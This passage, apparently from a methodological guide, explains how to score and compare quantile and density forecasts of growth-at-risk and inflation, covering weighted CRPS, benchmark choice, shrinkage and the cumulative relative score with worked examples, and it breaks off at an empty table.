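In both cases the loss at z is half the squared difference in the definition of the CRPS, so integrating over all z gives half the CRPS.

Like the quantile score, the CRPS has the units of the outcome. It equals the absolute error when a forecast puts all its probability on one number. In practice, researchers approximate the integral with a grid of quantile levels, which also lets them score quantile regressions without fitting a density.

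Gneiting and Ranjan (2011), in *Comparing Density Forecasts Using Threshold- and Quantile-Weighted Scoring Rules*, added a weight v(τ) to emphasise one part of the distribution:

quantile-weighted CRPS = 2 ∫₀¹ v(τ) QS(τ) dτ.

The usual weights are 1 for the whole distribution, τ(1 − τ) for the centre, (2τ − 1)² for both tails, (1 − τ)² for the left tail and τ² for the right. The weighted score is still proper if the weights are not negative and do not depend on the outcome, because the true quantiles minimise the expected score at every level and therefore also minimise its weighted sum.

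Papers scale these scores differently. For their one-month benchmark, Taveeapiradeecharoen and Aunsri report a score of 1.84 weighted towards both tails and an unweighted CRPS of 1.17. Weights that never exceed 1 cannot raise a score, so the two figures must be on different scales. A constant scale factor, such as 2, cancels in the ratio of two models' scores.

### How weights and grids change the ranking

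One model can score better than another at the 5% level but worse over the whole distribution. Suppose growth is 2 percent in nine quarters and −4 percent in one, and neither model changes its forecast from quarter to quarter.

| Level | Benchmark forecast | Candidate forecast | Benchmark mean score | Candidate mean score | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | −1 | −3 | 0.42 | 0.32 | 0.76 |
| 25% | 1 | −1 | 0.60 | 0.90 | 1.50 |
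| 50% | 2 | 1 | 0.30 | 0.70 | 2.33 |
| 75% | 3 | 3 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 1.00 |
| 95% | 5 | 5 | 0.18 | 0.18 | 1.00 |
| Average | | | 0.38 | 0.50 | 1.32 |

The candidate's lower 5% forecast increases its loss by 0.1 in each ordinary quarter but reduces it by 1.9 in the bad one. Its lower forecasts of the 25% quantile and the median add much more loss than the 5% forecast removes overall. The benchmark is therefore the better choice for someone who needs the whole distribution, although a bank supervisor who cares about the 5% quantile should prefer the candidate.

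The choice of quantile levels also matters. The next table compares the same forecasts on the five levels above and on 19 levels from 5% to 95%, with the missing quantiles filled in by linear interpolation.

| Weight | Emphasis | Ratio, 5 levels | Ratio, 19 levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Whole distribution | 1.32 | 1.29 |
| τ(1 − τ) | Centre | 1.52 | 1.37 |
| (2τ − 1)² | Both tails | 0.99 | 1.08 |
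| (1 − τ)² | Left tail | 1.22 | 1.32 |
| τ² | Right tail | 1.24 | 1.14 |

With the weights for both tails, the candidate scores slightly better than the benchmark on the grid of five levels but 8 percent worse on the grid of 19. The 5% level receives 38 percent of the total weight on the coarse grid but only 14 percent on the fine one, where the 10%, 15% and 20% levels also count as tail. Even with the left-tail weights, the benchmark scores better on both grids. These weights fall slowly, from 0.90 at the 5% level to 0.56 at the 25% level. A "left-tail" score therefore mostly reflects moderately bad outcomes, and the score at the 5% level itself is more useful to a reader interested in growth-at-risk.

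Part of the difference arises because the five levels are unevenly spaced. They are closer to the ends of the distribution than evenly spaced levels would be, so a simple average gives the tails more weight than the integral does. Researchers can correct this by weighting each level by the range of probabilities it represents. But neither grid includes a level below 5%, so neither is much use for judging forecasts of a one-in-a-hundred slump.

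Only one of the ten ratios in the table is below 1, and a researcher who chose the weights and the grid after seeing the results could report that one. Researchers should therefore choose both in advance, according to the purpose of the forecasts, just as they should fix the start of the holdout in advance.

### Scoring only the extreme outcomes

Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues (2015) showed in *Forecaster's Dilemma* that averaging the scores only over periods in which something extreme happened favours forecasters who always predict disaster. Newspapers informally judged forecasters this way after the 2008 financial crisis, when they celebrated the economists who had predicted it.

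One simulation generated 10,000 outcomes, each the sum of a predictable part and unpredictable noise with twice the variance. One forecaster knew the predictable part and gave the correct distribution. Another knew only the long-run distribution. A third, the "extremist", had the same information as the first but shifted every forecast up by 2.5, which is 2.5 standard deviations of the outcome.

| Forecaster | CRPS, all outcomes | CRPS, highest 5% of outcomes only | CRPS weighted towards high values, all outcomes |
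|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 0.46 | 0.96 | 0.018 |
| Long-run | 0.57 | 1.48 | 0.019 |
| Extremist | 2.05 | 0.79 | 0.575 |

The extremist had by far the worst score over all outcomes but the best over the extreme ones. This reversal depends on how predictable the outcomes are. When the noise was small, the correct forecaster scored best even on the extreme outcomes alone. Growth a year ahead is hard to predict, so the same reversal can occur in growth-at-risk comparisons.

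The quantile score also rewards exaggerated forecasts when only bad outcomes are scored. Suppose growth is normal with mean 2 and standard deviation 2, and an evaluator scores the 5% forecast only when growth is below −2. The forecaster then does best by forecasting −4.1, the 5% quantile of those bad outcomes. The true 5% quantile is −1.29, and growth falls below −4.1 only about once in 900 periods. The forecaster is not penalized for exaggerating because, as *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (2023) points out, nobody evaluates the forecast when the disaster does not happen.

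Averages over recession quarters raise the same difficulty, because recessions are defined by low growth. They can help explain where a model gained or lost but cannot show which model forecasts better. Selecting periods by what was known at the forecast origin avoids this difficulty. For instance, a researcher can compare scores over all quarters that began with tight financial conditions, which include false alarms as well as slumps.

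A researcher can focus on extreme values without discarding any periods by putting the weight inside the score. The last column of the table does this with a version of the CRPS that counts only the gaps at values of z above a threshold. This score penalizes the extremist in every period when the predicted high values don't occur, which restores the correct ranking. de Punder, Diks and colleagues (2025), in *Localizing Strictly Proper Scoring Rules*, extend the idea to many other scores by censoring. They replace every outcome outside the region of interest with a single result, "outside", do the same to the forecast distribution, and then apply the ordinary score. The probability that a forecast gives to the whole region still counts. If only the shape of the distribution within the region counted, a forecaster who gave a slump a 1 percent chance could score the same as one who gave it 10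 percent.

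## Choosing the benchmark

The same forecasts can have a ratio of 0.85 against one benchmark and 1.05 against another, because the ratio also depends on the benchmark's accuracy. Researchers should choose a benchmark that suits their question. Four kinds of benchmark are common in work on growth-at-risk.

| Benchmark | Information it uses | Question it suits |
|---|---|---|
| Historical quantile | Past outcomes | Does the candidate have any skill in telling risky periods from safe ones? |
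| Autoregressive quantile regression | Current growth | Do other predictors help? |
| Quantile regression on growth and financial conditions | Current growth and the NFCI | Does the candidate improve on standard growth-at-risk? |
| Volatility model | Often the same predictors | Do the quantiles need separate modelling? |

The historical quantile is the sample quantile of all outcomes known at the forecast origin. With 100 past outcomes, the 5% forecast is roughly the fifth lowest. Researchers recompute it at each origin, as they do for every other model, but it changes slowly and does not adjust for current conditions.

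A volatility model forecasts a mean and a variance and derives every quantile from them, usually with a symmetric distribution. It is the right benchmark for the claim that growth needs a separate model for each quantile. Carriero, Clark and Marcellino point out in *Capturing Macroeconomic Tail Risks with Bayesian Vector Autoregressions* that a symmetric distribution can produce the pattern described earlier, in which downside risk varies more than upside risk. Suppose growth is normal with mean 3 and standard deviation 1.5 in calm times, and with mean 1.5 and standard deviation 2.4 when credit is tight. Tight credit then lowers the 5% quantile from 0.5 to −2.4 but leaves the 95% quantile near 5.5.

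Surprenant used three benchmarks of this type: one with constant variance, one whose variance depends on recent shocks (a GARCH model), and one whose variance drifts randomly (stochastic volatility). If a quantile regression beats only the first, it may have detected nothing more than changing volatility, which the other two also capture. All the models used the target variable and the NFCI with one lag and implied a linear conditional mean, so differences in their scores came mainly from how they described the spread and shape of the distribution.

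### The historical quantile and R1

The ratio to the historical quantile has a counterpart within the estimation sample, which Koenker and Machado (1999) introduced in *Goodness of Fit and Related Inference Processes for Quantile Regression*. Their measure, R1, is the quantile version of the familiar R². EViews' *User's Guide* defines it from two minimised losses, one for the full regression and one for a regression with only a constant:

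R1 = 1 − (total quantile score of the full regression) / (total quantile score with only a constant).

The constant-only regression returns the sample quantile, so R1 is a skill score with the historical quantile as its benchmark. An R1 of 0.2 means the predictors reduce the loss by 20 percent, which corresponds to a relative quantile score of 0.8.

R1 can differ greatly across quantile levels. *On Assessing Model Adequacy in Linear Quantile Regression* (Noh, El Ghouch and Van Keilegom, 2011) gives an example in which a predictor changes the spread of the outcome but not its mean. The ordinary R² and R1 at the median are both zero, but R1 is positive at the other levels. A financial index could therefore help forecast growth-at-risk even if it doesn't help forecast typical growth.

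Adding predictors never raises the total score within the estimation sample, so R1 lies between 0 and 1 there. Out of sample the same calculation can give a negative number. Noh and colleagues worked out how much R1 rises when researchers add useless predictors. If d predictors have no real effect and the errors are independent of them, then in large samples n × R1 follows a chi-squared distribution with d degrees of freedom, multiplied by

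τ(1 − τ) / (2fS),

where f is the density of the errors at the quantile and S is the expected quantile score of the true quantile. With normal errors the multiplier is 0.79 at the median and 2.2 at the 5% level. The mean of the chi-squared distribution is d, so in a sample of 100 each useless predictor raises R1 by about 0.8 percentage points at the median and 2.2 points at the 5% level.

Replying to a mailing-list question about how to compute a statistic like R1, Koenker (2013) wrote that "R-squared is evil" and recommended a formal test for comparing nested models, where one is a special case of the other. In a 5% quantile regression with 100 observations, four useless predictors would produce an in-sample R1 close to 0.1, and a value of 0.1 is little guide to how the model will forecast.

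### Estimation noise in the tail

Quantile regression is a natural benchmark because it minimises the same loss that researchers use to score the forecasts, and because it assumes no particular shape for the distribution. It is also convenient for testing a new predictor, since researchers can add it to the regression and leave everything else unchanged.

Its weakness is that few observations determine the coefficients of a 5% regression. Carriero, Clark and Marcellino (2022), in the Cleveland Fed working paper *Specification Choices in Quantile Regression for Empirical Macroeconomics*, applied the rule of thumb mentioned earlier to the standard growth-at-risk regression. With about 40 years of quarterly data and three coefficients, the regression has about 2.7 expected tail outcomes per coefficient, while the rule requires more than 15 or 20.

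A rough calculation shows what this costs in forecast accuracy. The slope of the expected score is F(q) − τ, so its curvature is the density f, and a small error e in the forecast quantile adds about fe²/2 to the expected score. If the errors are independent and identically distributed, estimating k coefficients from n observations gives an average squared error of about kτ(1 − τ)/(nf²). The expected increase in the score is therefore about kτ(1 − τ)/(2nf). As a share of the true quantile's expected score, it is

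(k/n) × τ(1 − τ) / (2fS).

This is the same multiplier as in R1. Adding a useless predictor improves the score in the estimation sample and worsens it out of sample by about the same amount. The table applies the formula to normal errors.

| Quarters in the estimation sample | Expected outcomes below the 5% quantile | Chance of one or none | Added loss at 5%, constant only | Added loss at 5%, three coefficients | Added loss at the median, three coefficients |
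|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 2.5 | 28% | 4.5% | 13.4% | 4.7% |
| 100 | 5 | 4% | 2.2% | 6.7% | 2.4% |
| 200 | 10 | 0.04% | 1.1% | 3.3% | 1.2% |

With 100 quarters of data, if growth and the NFCI had no predictive value, the historical quantile would have a score ratio of about 1.022/1.067 = 0.96 against the regression. A candidate can therefore beat quantile regression by 4 percent for the 5% quantile, and by 8 percent with 50 quarters, only because it estimates fewer coefficients. The formula is a large-sample approximation and probably understates the problem for growth over four quarters, because those outcomes overlap.

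### Reducing the noise by shrinkage

Shrinkage pulls a model's coefficients towards zero, which reduces estimation variance but adds some bias. If a candidate uses shrinkage and the benchmark does not, the ratio may reflect the shrinkage more than anything else about the candidate. The Cleveland Fed paper measured how large this effect can be.

It covered five applications with US quarterly data. Three forecast GDP growth, each with a different set of predictors: a small set (current growth and the NFCI), a large set of 9 and a very large set of 29. The other two forecast changes in unemployment and in inflation. The forecasts ran from 1985 to 2019 with an expanding estimation window, at horizons of 1, 4 and 12 quarters and at 11 quantile levels from 5% to 95%. At the first forecast origin, the growth regressions had only about 54 observations.

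The paper compared plain quantile regression with these alternatives:

- *Averaging* fits a separate regression for each indicator, together with the lagged outcome, and averages the forecasts.
- *Partial quantile regression* first runs a quantile regression on each indicator separately, uses the results to combine the indicators into a single factor, and then forecasts with that factor and the lagged outcome.
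- *Ridge* regression adds a penalty on the sum of squared coefficients. The paper chose the size of the penalty at each origin from the scores up to then.
- *Bayesian* quantile regression uses a prior distribution centred on zero for the coefficients. The Minnesota prior shrinks the coefficients of the other predictors more than that of the lagged outcome, and the paper tried it both with a fixed strength and with a strength estimated from the data. The horseshoe prior shrinks weak predictors heavily but leaves strong ones nearly alone.

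The table gives relative quantile scores at the four-quarter horizon for the tail that matters most in each application, which is the upper tail for unemployment and inflation.

| Method | Growth, 2 predictors, 5% | Growth, 9 predictors, 5% | Growth, 29 predictors, 5% | Unemployment, 95% | Inflation, 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Averaging | – | 0.89 | 1.02 | 0.92 | 0.84 |
| Partial | – | 0.78 | 0.70 | 0.52 | 0.76 |
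| Ridge | 1.11 | 1.10 | 1.13 | 0.80 | 0.74 |
| Minnesota, fixed | 1.10 | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.75 | 0.83 |
| Minnesota, estimated | 1.02 | 1.05 | 1.05 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Horseshoe | 0.99 | 1.02 | 0.99 | 0.92 | 0.89 |

Plain quantile regression was a weak benchmark for unemployment and inflation, where every form of shrinkage beat it in the upper tail. For growth with two predictors, it was hard to beat. By the approximation above, estimation noise should have added around 6 percent to its score at the 5% quantile over this holdout, yet ridge and the fixed Minnesota prior scored about 10 percent worse than it did. Shrinking the NFCI coefficient probably removed more signal than noise. A tighter Minnesota prior made the growth forecasts even worse. At the median, where the NFCI matters less, ridge improved the score by 8 percent.

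The benchmark for all three sets of predictors in the growth results was the plain regression on growth and the NFCI, so some of the ratios combine the effects of added predictors and a different method. The 0.70 for partial quantile regression, for example, reflects both 27 additional predictors and the change of method, so it cannot show how much of the gain came from shrinkage. The choice of benchmark is understandable, since a plain regression with 30 coefficients and 54 observations would have been hopeless. *Horseshoe prior Bayesian quantile regression* notes that simple quantile regression often becomes imprecise or infeasible with this many predictors.

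The tail results also rest on few events. In 35 years of quarterly outcomes, about seven should fall below a 5% quantile. The ratio of 0.70 was significant only at the 10 percent level, and the 0.78 was not significant. Partial quantile regression was also erratic, with a ratio of 1.42 for the 5% quantile of inflation and very volatile forecasts for unemployment and inflation at the longer horizons. An estimator designed for extreme quantiles, the remedy under the rule of thumb, produced forecasts very similar to those of plain quantile regression.

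The journal version, Carriero, Clark and Marcellino (2025), has the same title but a different conclusion. In the 2022 version, partial quantile regression looked best overall, and among the other methods neither the Bayesian nor the non-Bayesian ones had a clear edge. The 2025 version found that Bayesian quantile regression dominates. According to Costa's *A Fresh Perspective on Quantile Regression in Macroeconomics*, it covers ten applications, including GDP growth in other advanced economies. Marcellino (2025) summarizes the published results in *An improved model to forecast tail risk to macro indicators* and writes that the gains are relatively large and consistent in applications with more than a few predictors.

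The ranking of shrinkage methods changed between the two versions, but shrinkage generally helped in both. A researcher whose candidate model uses many predictors should therefore include a benchmark with shrinkage. For the 5% quantile of growth with two predictors, the 2022 results give no reason to replace the plain regression.

### One predictor against four benchmarks

Ortiz and Rodrigo show how a result can depend on the benchmark even when the candidate differs from it by a single predictor. The predictor was Hidden Dissent, an index of disagreement that appears in the minutes of Federal Reserve meetings but not in the vote. Tsang and Yang created it by training a language model to recognise how members express formal dissent and then applying the model to the minutes of every meeting.

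Most growth-at-risk studies test a new predictor by adding it to a regression on current growth and the NFCI. Ortiz and Rodrigo object that the predictor may then add only public information missing from those two variables. They therefore added the index to four regressions, two of which included 123 public economic and financial series. They scored the forecasts at 19 quantile levels from 5% to 95%, for 70 overlapping four-quarter outcomes. The table gives the percentage reduction in the total quantile score from adding the index to each benchmark.

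| Benchmark | All 19 levels | 5% to 25% | 30% to 70% | 75% to 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Growth | 4.2 | no gain | 5.5 | 4.3 |
| Growth and NFCI | 5.0 | −0.3 | 8.3 | about 1 |
| Growth and 123 series | **4.1** | 0.0 | 5.6 | 4.3 |
| Growth, 123 series and NFCI | 5.9 | **4.5** | 8.3 | 1.1 |

The two figures in bold come from the tests that Ortiz and Rodrigo fixed in advance. After adjusting for the number of predictors they tested, the p-values were 0.048 for the whole distribution and 0.045 for the lower levels, so the evidence is modest. The larger gain of 5.9 percent had a much smaller unadjusted p-value, but it did not come from either planned test.

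The gain for the whole distribution is fairly convincing because it appears against all four benchmarks. When Ortiz and Rodrigo rebuilt the 123 series from the data available at each forecast origin, the gain fell only from 4.1 to 3.8 percent. Most of the gain comes from the centre of the distribution. Growth tended to be higher than the public data implied when disagreement was high, and lower when disagreement was low.

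A larger gain over the benchmark does not always mean a better forecast. At the central levels, adding the index reduced the loss by 5.6 percent when the benchmark excluded the NFCI and by 8.3 percent when it included the NFCI. But the benchmark with the NFCI was weaker, because adding the NFCI had raised the central loss by 3.9 percent. Relative to the regression on growth and the 123 series, the central loss was 0.952 with both the index and the NFCI and 0.944 with the index alone.

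The lower-tail gain is much less certain because it appears against only one of the four benchmarks. That benchmark was the strongest at the lower levels, where adding the NFCI to the 123 series had reduced the loss by 16 percent. Disagreement may help only once the model accounts for both financial conditions and the wider economy. Against this benchmark, the index improved the score by 10.0 percent at the 25% level and 6.1 percent at the 20% level. At the 5% level, the usual one for growth-at-risk, it made the score 1.3 percent worse, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

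The gains may also come from how the models treated the predictors. The benchmarks with 123 series used ridge penalties on those series, while the index entered without a penalty. An unpenalised predictor can stand in for public information that the penalty suppresses. In a planned check, Ortiz and Rodrigo penalised the index as heavily as the other series, and the gains almost disappeared, falling to 0.03 percent for the whole distribution and 0.11 percent at the lower levels. They argue that a penalty strong enough for 123 correlated series would shrink the coefficient on any single predictor almost to zero, however useful the predictor. In the lower tail, the penalty reduced the typical coefficient to 7 percent of its unpenalised size.

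This reply works for the central gain, which was just as large in the two simple regressions, where no predictor had a penalty. It does not settle the lower-tail result, because the simple regressions showed no gain there. Ortiz and Rodrigo acknowledge that the lower-tail result is the only one that depends on the treatment of the index.

They also checked whether the large benchmark, with its 123 series, was as strong as it looked. They had chosen the strongest penalty whose results on earlier data were statistically indistinguishable from the best. At the central and upper quantile levels, this penalty was so strong that the 123 series barely affected the forecasts. When they instead used the penalty with the lowest loss on the earlier data, the index's gain for the whole distribution rose from 4.1 to 5.5 percent. The gain from a second measure of disagreement, the share of paragraphs in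 the minutes that attribute different views to different groups, fell from 3.5 percent (p = 0.019) to 1.2 percent (p = 0.13). Much of what this measure had seemed to add was therefore public information that the first benchmark had not used.

Adding professional forecasters' median growth forecast to the benchmark raised the central gain from the index to 12.6 percent. But at the lower levels the gain was 5.2 percent, compared with 7.0 percent without the professional forecast over the same estimation history, and it was no longer statistically significant. Half of that gain came from the 2008 outcome alone.

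### Making the comparison fair

A comparison is easiest to interpret if the candidate and the benchmark differ in only one respect. If the question is about a new method, both models should use the same predictors and data vintages. If it is about a new predictor, both should use the same method. A researcher who wants to change both can run all four combinations. For example, if the candidate is a Bayesian regression with ten predictors and the benchmark is a plain regression with two of them, the researcher can also score a Bayesian regression with the benchmark's two predictors and, if the sample allows, a plain regression with all ten. Comparing the scores then separates the contribution of the extra predictors from that of the Bayesian method.

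The researcher should also put the same effort into tuning both models. Someone who tries twenty versions of the candidate and one version of the benchmark will probably find a candidate that wins by luck. If the researcher adjusts the candidate's penalty at every origin, they should do the same for a benchmark that has a penalty. Ortiz and Rodrigo went further and chose the penalties using the benchmark alone, so that the choice could not favour the index.

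The estimation samples should match as well, even when a new predictor has a shorter history. The Hidden Dissent index begins in 1994 and the public series in 1973. If the candidate had used only data from 1994 onwards, the comparison would have mixed the value of the index with the effect of losing two decades of data. Ortiz and Rodrigo standardised the index over the years it covers and set it to zero before that, so both models used the same observations. Researchers can also start both models in 1994, but this makes the 5% quantile regression noisier.

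After estimation, researchers should process the candidate's and the benchmark's forecasts in the same way. If they sort the candidate's crossed quantiles or fit a density to its quantiles, they should do the same for the benchmark, since either step can change the scores.

Every comparison should include at least one simple benchmark and one strong one. The historical quantile is a good simple benchmark because it has little estimation noise. If quantile regression scores 15 percent worse than the historical quantile, a candidate that beats quantile regression by 10 percent is still worse than the historical quantile, which ignores current conditions. The strong benchmark should be the best model reasonably available without the new idea. For the 5% quantile of growth, this may be the plain regression on growth and the NFCI. With many predictors, it should include some form of shrinkage.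 Researchers should choose the strong benchmark using data from before the holdout, because picking the one that later scored best would give it the benefit of hindsight.

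## Computing and reading the cumulative relative score

Once every model has a score for every target date, the comparison takes little arithmetic. Let a_t be the candidate's quantile score in period t of the holdout and b_t the benchmark's, and let A_n and B_n be their running totals after n periods. The cumulative mean quantile scores are A_n / n and B_n / n, and the relative quantile score is their ratio:

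R_n = (A_n / n) / (B_n / n) = A_n / B_n.

Most papers report only the last value of R_n, which covers the whole holdout. A plot of R_n for every n also shows when the candidate improved or worsened relative to the benchmark. The plot should use target dates, because a score can be computed only once the outcome is known. At a twelve-quarter horizon, plotting by forecast origin would shift the curve three years earlier.

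Dividing by a benchmark also shows whether a gain is large enough to matter. *Uncertainty Quantification in Forecast Comparisons* (Pohle, Zahn and Lerch, 2026) gives the example that a 10 percent improvement might justify adopting a new model, while a 1 percent improvement might not. The division makes sense only if expected scores are positive, as they are for the quantile score and the CRPS unless the forecaster has perfect foresight. The log score, another common score for densities, can be positive or negative, and changing the units of the outcome adds a constant to it, which would change the ratio.

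### How one period moves the ratio

The new total for the candidate is A_n = R_(n−1) × B_(n−1) + a_n. Dividing by B_n and subtracting R_(n−1) gives the update rule:

R_n − R_(n−1) = (b_n / B_n) × (a_n / b_n − R_(n−1)).

The second factor compares the ratio of the two scores in the latest period with the ratio so far. The first is the latest period's share of the benchmark's total loss, and it determines how far the ratio moves. (If the benchmark scores exactly zero in a period, a_n / b_n does not exist, but the equivalent form (a_n − R_(n−1) × b_n) / B_n still works.)

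The example below covers eight quarters of growth, with forecasts of the 10% quantile. The last column is the running total of the score differences, candidate minus benchmark.

| Quarter | Outcome | Benchmark forecast | Candidate forecast | Benchmark score | Candidate score | R_n | Cumulative difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | −1 | −0.5 | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.83 | −0.05 |
| 2 | 3 | −1 | −0.5 | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.86 | −0.10 |
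| 3 | 1 | −1.5 | −1 | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.84 | −0.15 |
| 4 | 2.5 | −1 | −0.5 | 0.35 | 0.30 | 0.85 | −0.20 |
| 5 | −4 | −2 | −1 | 1.80 | 2.70 | 1.23 | 0.70 |
| 6 | 1 | −3 | −1.5 | 0.40 | 0.25 | 1.16 | 0.55 |
| 7 | 2 | −2 | −1 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 1.12 | 0.45 |
| 8 | 2.5 | −1.5 | −0.5 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 1.08 | 0.35 |

The candidate scores better than the benchmark in seven of the eight quarters, but its cumulative score is 8 percent worse. It gains a total of 0.55 in those seven quarters and loses 0.90 in the fifth, when growth falls to −4 and its forecast is one point higher than the benchmark's. The fifth quarter accounts for 58 percent of the benchmark's cumulative score up to then (1.80 of 3.10), so the cumulative ratio moves 58 percent of the way from 0.85, its value after four quarters, to 1.50, the ratio for the fifth quarter alone.

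Averaging the eight single-quarter ratios would give 0.87 and the wrong winner. R_n is also an average of those ratios, but it weights each one by the benchmark's score in that quarter:

R_n = Σ (b_t / B_n) × (a_t / b_t).

Of the eight quarters, the fifth has a weight of 42 percent in R_n, compared with one-eighth in the simple average. Periods in which the benchmark did badly therefore dominate the relative score, as they should, because most of the loss occurred then. A candidate's large losses still raise the ratio when the benchmark does well. If the benchmark had forecast −4 exactly in the fifth quarter, its score would have been zero, and the candidate's 2.70 would have raised the ratio from 0.85 to 2.92.

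### Early jumps and later inertia

R_1 depends only on the first quarter, and each of the next few quarters can still change the ratio a lot. With forecasts of a low quantile, until an outcome falls below one of the forecasts, every score is τ times the distance from the forecast up to the outcome. The model with the higher forecasts on average is therefore ahead, and the first four quarters of the example show only that the candidate was less pessimistic than the benchmark. At the 5% level this phase can be long. If exceedances are independent and the forecasts are correct, the chance of none in the first 20 quarters is 36 percent. It helps to mark the exceedances on the plot and to ignore the curve before the first few of them.

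For the same forecasts and outcomes, the order of the quarters affects the whole curve except its last point. If the slump in the example had come first, the ratio would have started at 1.50 and fallen every quarter to 1.08, as if the model kept improving. If the slump had come last, the ratio would have been 0.78 after seven quarters and then jumped to 1.08.

The curve reacts more slowly later in the holdout because each new period adds little to B_n. Suppose the two models have equal cumulative scores after 80 quarters. If the candidate then scores 20 percent better in each of the next 20 quarters and the benchmark's average score is unchanged, the ratio falls only to 0.96. An early lead can also keep the ratio below 1 after the candidate becomes the worse model. If the candidate scores 20 percent better for 40 quarters and 5 percent worse for the next 60, the ratio after 100 quarters is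 0.95, although the candidate has been worse for the last fifteen years.

A reader can calculate the relative score for any stretch of the holdout from the running totals at its two ends. For the last three quarters of the example, the score is (4.65 − 3.80) / (4.30 − 3.10) = 0.71. The plotted ratio alone is not enough, because it leaves out the size of the benchmark's loss. Researchers who publish the curve should also publish the benchmark's cumulative mean or, better, both series of period scores.

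### Ratio, skill score or cumulative difference

Papers express the same comparison in several ways. The table gives the example's results in the five most common forms.

| Form | Formula | Better than benchmark if | After quarter 4 | After quarter 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ratio | R | below 1 | 0.85 | 1.08 |
| Percentage difference | 100 × (R − 1) | negative | −15.4 | 8.1 |
| Skill score | 1 − R | positive | 0.154 | −0.081 |
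| Log ratio | 100 × ln R | negative | −16.7 | 7.8 |
| Cumulative difference | A − B | negative | −0.20 | 0.35 |

Gneiting and Raftery explain that atmospheric scientists introduced the skill score because some places and seasons are harder to forecast than others, which makes raw scores from different situations hard to compare. In its general form, the skill score is the forecaster's improvement over a reference forecast divided by the improvement an ideal forecast would achieve. The ideal forecast equals the outcome, so its quantile score is zero and the formula reduces to 1 − R.

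Nobody can reach this ideal when outcomes are uncertain, so the highest attainable skill score is below 1 and can be quite low. In the earlier example of normally distributed growth, a benchmark that always forecasts −2 has an expected score of 0.42 and the true 10% quantile has one of 0.35, so even a forecaster who knows this quantile has an expected skill of only about one-sixth.

Percentages also depend on which model is the benchmark. Over the eight quarters, the candidate's loss is 8.1 percent higher than the benchmark's, but the benchmark's is 7.5 percent lower than the candidate's. Log ratios avoid this asymmetry because swapping the models changes only the sign. The asymmetry hardly matters when the ratio is near 1, but it does for large gains. At a ratio of 0.28, the candidate's loss is 72 percent lower than the benchmark's, while the benchmark's is 257 percent higher than the candidate's.

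The cumulative difference is the best of the five for seeing when a model did well. Its slope over any stretch is the average score difference in that stretch, whatever happened earlier. The line falls in periods when the candidate does better than the benchmark and rises when it does worse. In the example, it falls in every quarter except the fifth.

The slope of the ratio has a different meaning. By the update rule, R_n falls whenever the latest period's ratio is below R_{n-1}, even if the candidate did worse than the benchmark in that period. Suppose that in a ninth quarter the candidate scores 0.42 and the benchmark 0.40. The ratio falls from 1.081 to 1.079, while the cumulative difference rises from 0.35 to 0.37. In quarters 2 and 4 of the table, the ratio rises even though the candidate beats the benchmark.

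The cumulative difference is measured in the outcome's units, such as percentage points of growth, and tends to grow with the length of the holdout. The same proportional advantage also produces a steeper line in volatile times. The difference therefore cannot be compared across countries or variables without some adjustment. Plotting both the difference and the ratio is more useful than plotting either alone, because the difference shows when a model outperforms the benchmark and the ratio shows by how much. Formal tests are needed to judge whether any movement in the plots is more than chance.

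### Why the ratio is not a proper score

A forecaster minimizes the expected quantile score by reporting the true quantile. Reporting a different value may give a lower expected ratio of that score to the benchmark's, because the benchmark's score also depends on the outcome. The ratio gives extra weight to outcomes for which the benchmark did well.

For example, suppose growth in each period is independently 2 with probability 0.85 and −4 (a slump) with probability 0.15, and the benchmark always forecasts −2. Slumps have a probability above 10%, so the true 10% quantile is −4. An honest forecaster who reports −4 scores 0.6 in an ordinary period and zero in a slump. Another who reports 2, as if there were no risk, scores zero in an ordinary period and 5.4 in a slump. The honest forecaster's expected score is 0.51 and the other's is 0.81. But over a single period, the expected ratio of the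 forecaster's score to the benchmark's is 0.85 × 0.6/0.4 = 1.28 for the honest forecaster and 0.15 × 5.4/1.8 = 0.45 for the other.

| Periods in the ratio | Expected ratio, honest forecast of −4 | Expected ratio, forecast of 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.28 | 0.45 |
| 4 | 1.03 | 0.94 |
| 8 | 0.94 | 1.12 |
| Unlimited | 0.84 | 1.33 |

The benefit of misreporting disappears as the holdout grows, because the benchmark's mean score stabilizes and dividing by it becomes like dividing by a constant. Gneiting and Raftery note that skill scores are usually improper even when the underlying score is proper. They credit Murphy (1973) with showing that the skill score for yes-or-no events is asymptotically proper, meaning that misreporting brings negligible benefit when there are many independent forecasts. They suggest that similar arguments may apply to other scores. *Variable transformations in consistent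 loss functions* (2025) likewise limits the guarantee to large test samples.

Pohle and colleagues write that skill scores do give forecasters the right incentive. This is not a real disagreement, because they define the skill score as a ratio of two expected scores. The benchmark's expected score is a fixed number, so dividing by it doesn't change which forecast is best. The problem arises with the ratio of realised averages, which is the only one anyone can compute.

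In most macroeconomic comparisons this matters little. Once the outcomes are known, every candidate's total has the same denominator, so the ratio and the mean score rank the models identically. It matters more in contests with few rounds, where forecasters can adapt to the rules. *Learning to forecast* (Bracher, Koster and colleagues, 2023) describes a university course in which students forecast the German stock index and the weather each week, with only 13 or 14 rounds per variable. The organisers sensibly made the quantile score itself the main performance measure and used simple benchmarks, fixed in advance, only for context, for instance through skill scores.

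The average of single-period ratios, which gave the misleading 0.87 in the example above, remains improper however many periods it includes. Adding periods only makes it a more precise estimate of the expected ratio for one period (the first row of the table).

### Inflation forecasts relative to a random walk

Pfarrhofer applied these calculations to quarterly inflation in the US, the UK and the euro area. The estimation window began with the first 50 quarters and expanded over time, and the holdout ran to the end of 2020. The holdout contained roughly 240 quarters for one-quarter-ahead US forecasts but about 70 for the euro area. The benchmark was a random walk with stochastic volatility, in which inflation changes each quarter by an unpredictable amount.

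The main candidates were two models of trend inflation. The unobserved-component model treats inflation as a slow-moving trend plus noise, and lets the volatility of both change over time. Pfarrhofer's new model gives each quantile its own slow-moving trend, estimated by quantile regression. The table shows results for the 5% quantile of US inflation. Pfarrhofer published the first three columns of scores and ratios, and the rest are calculated from those.

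| Quarters ahead | Random walk, score | Unobserved component, ratio | Quantile trend, ratio | Unobserved component, score | Quantile trend, score | Quantile trend relative to unobserved component |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
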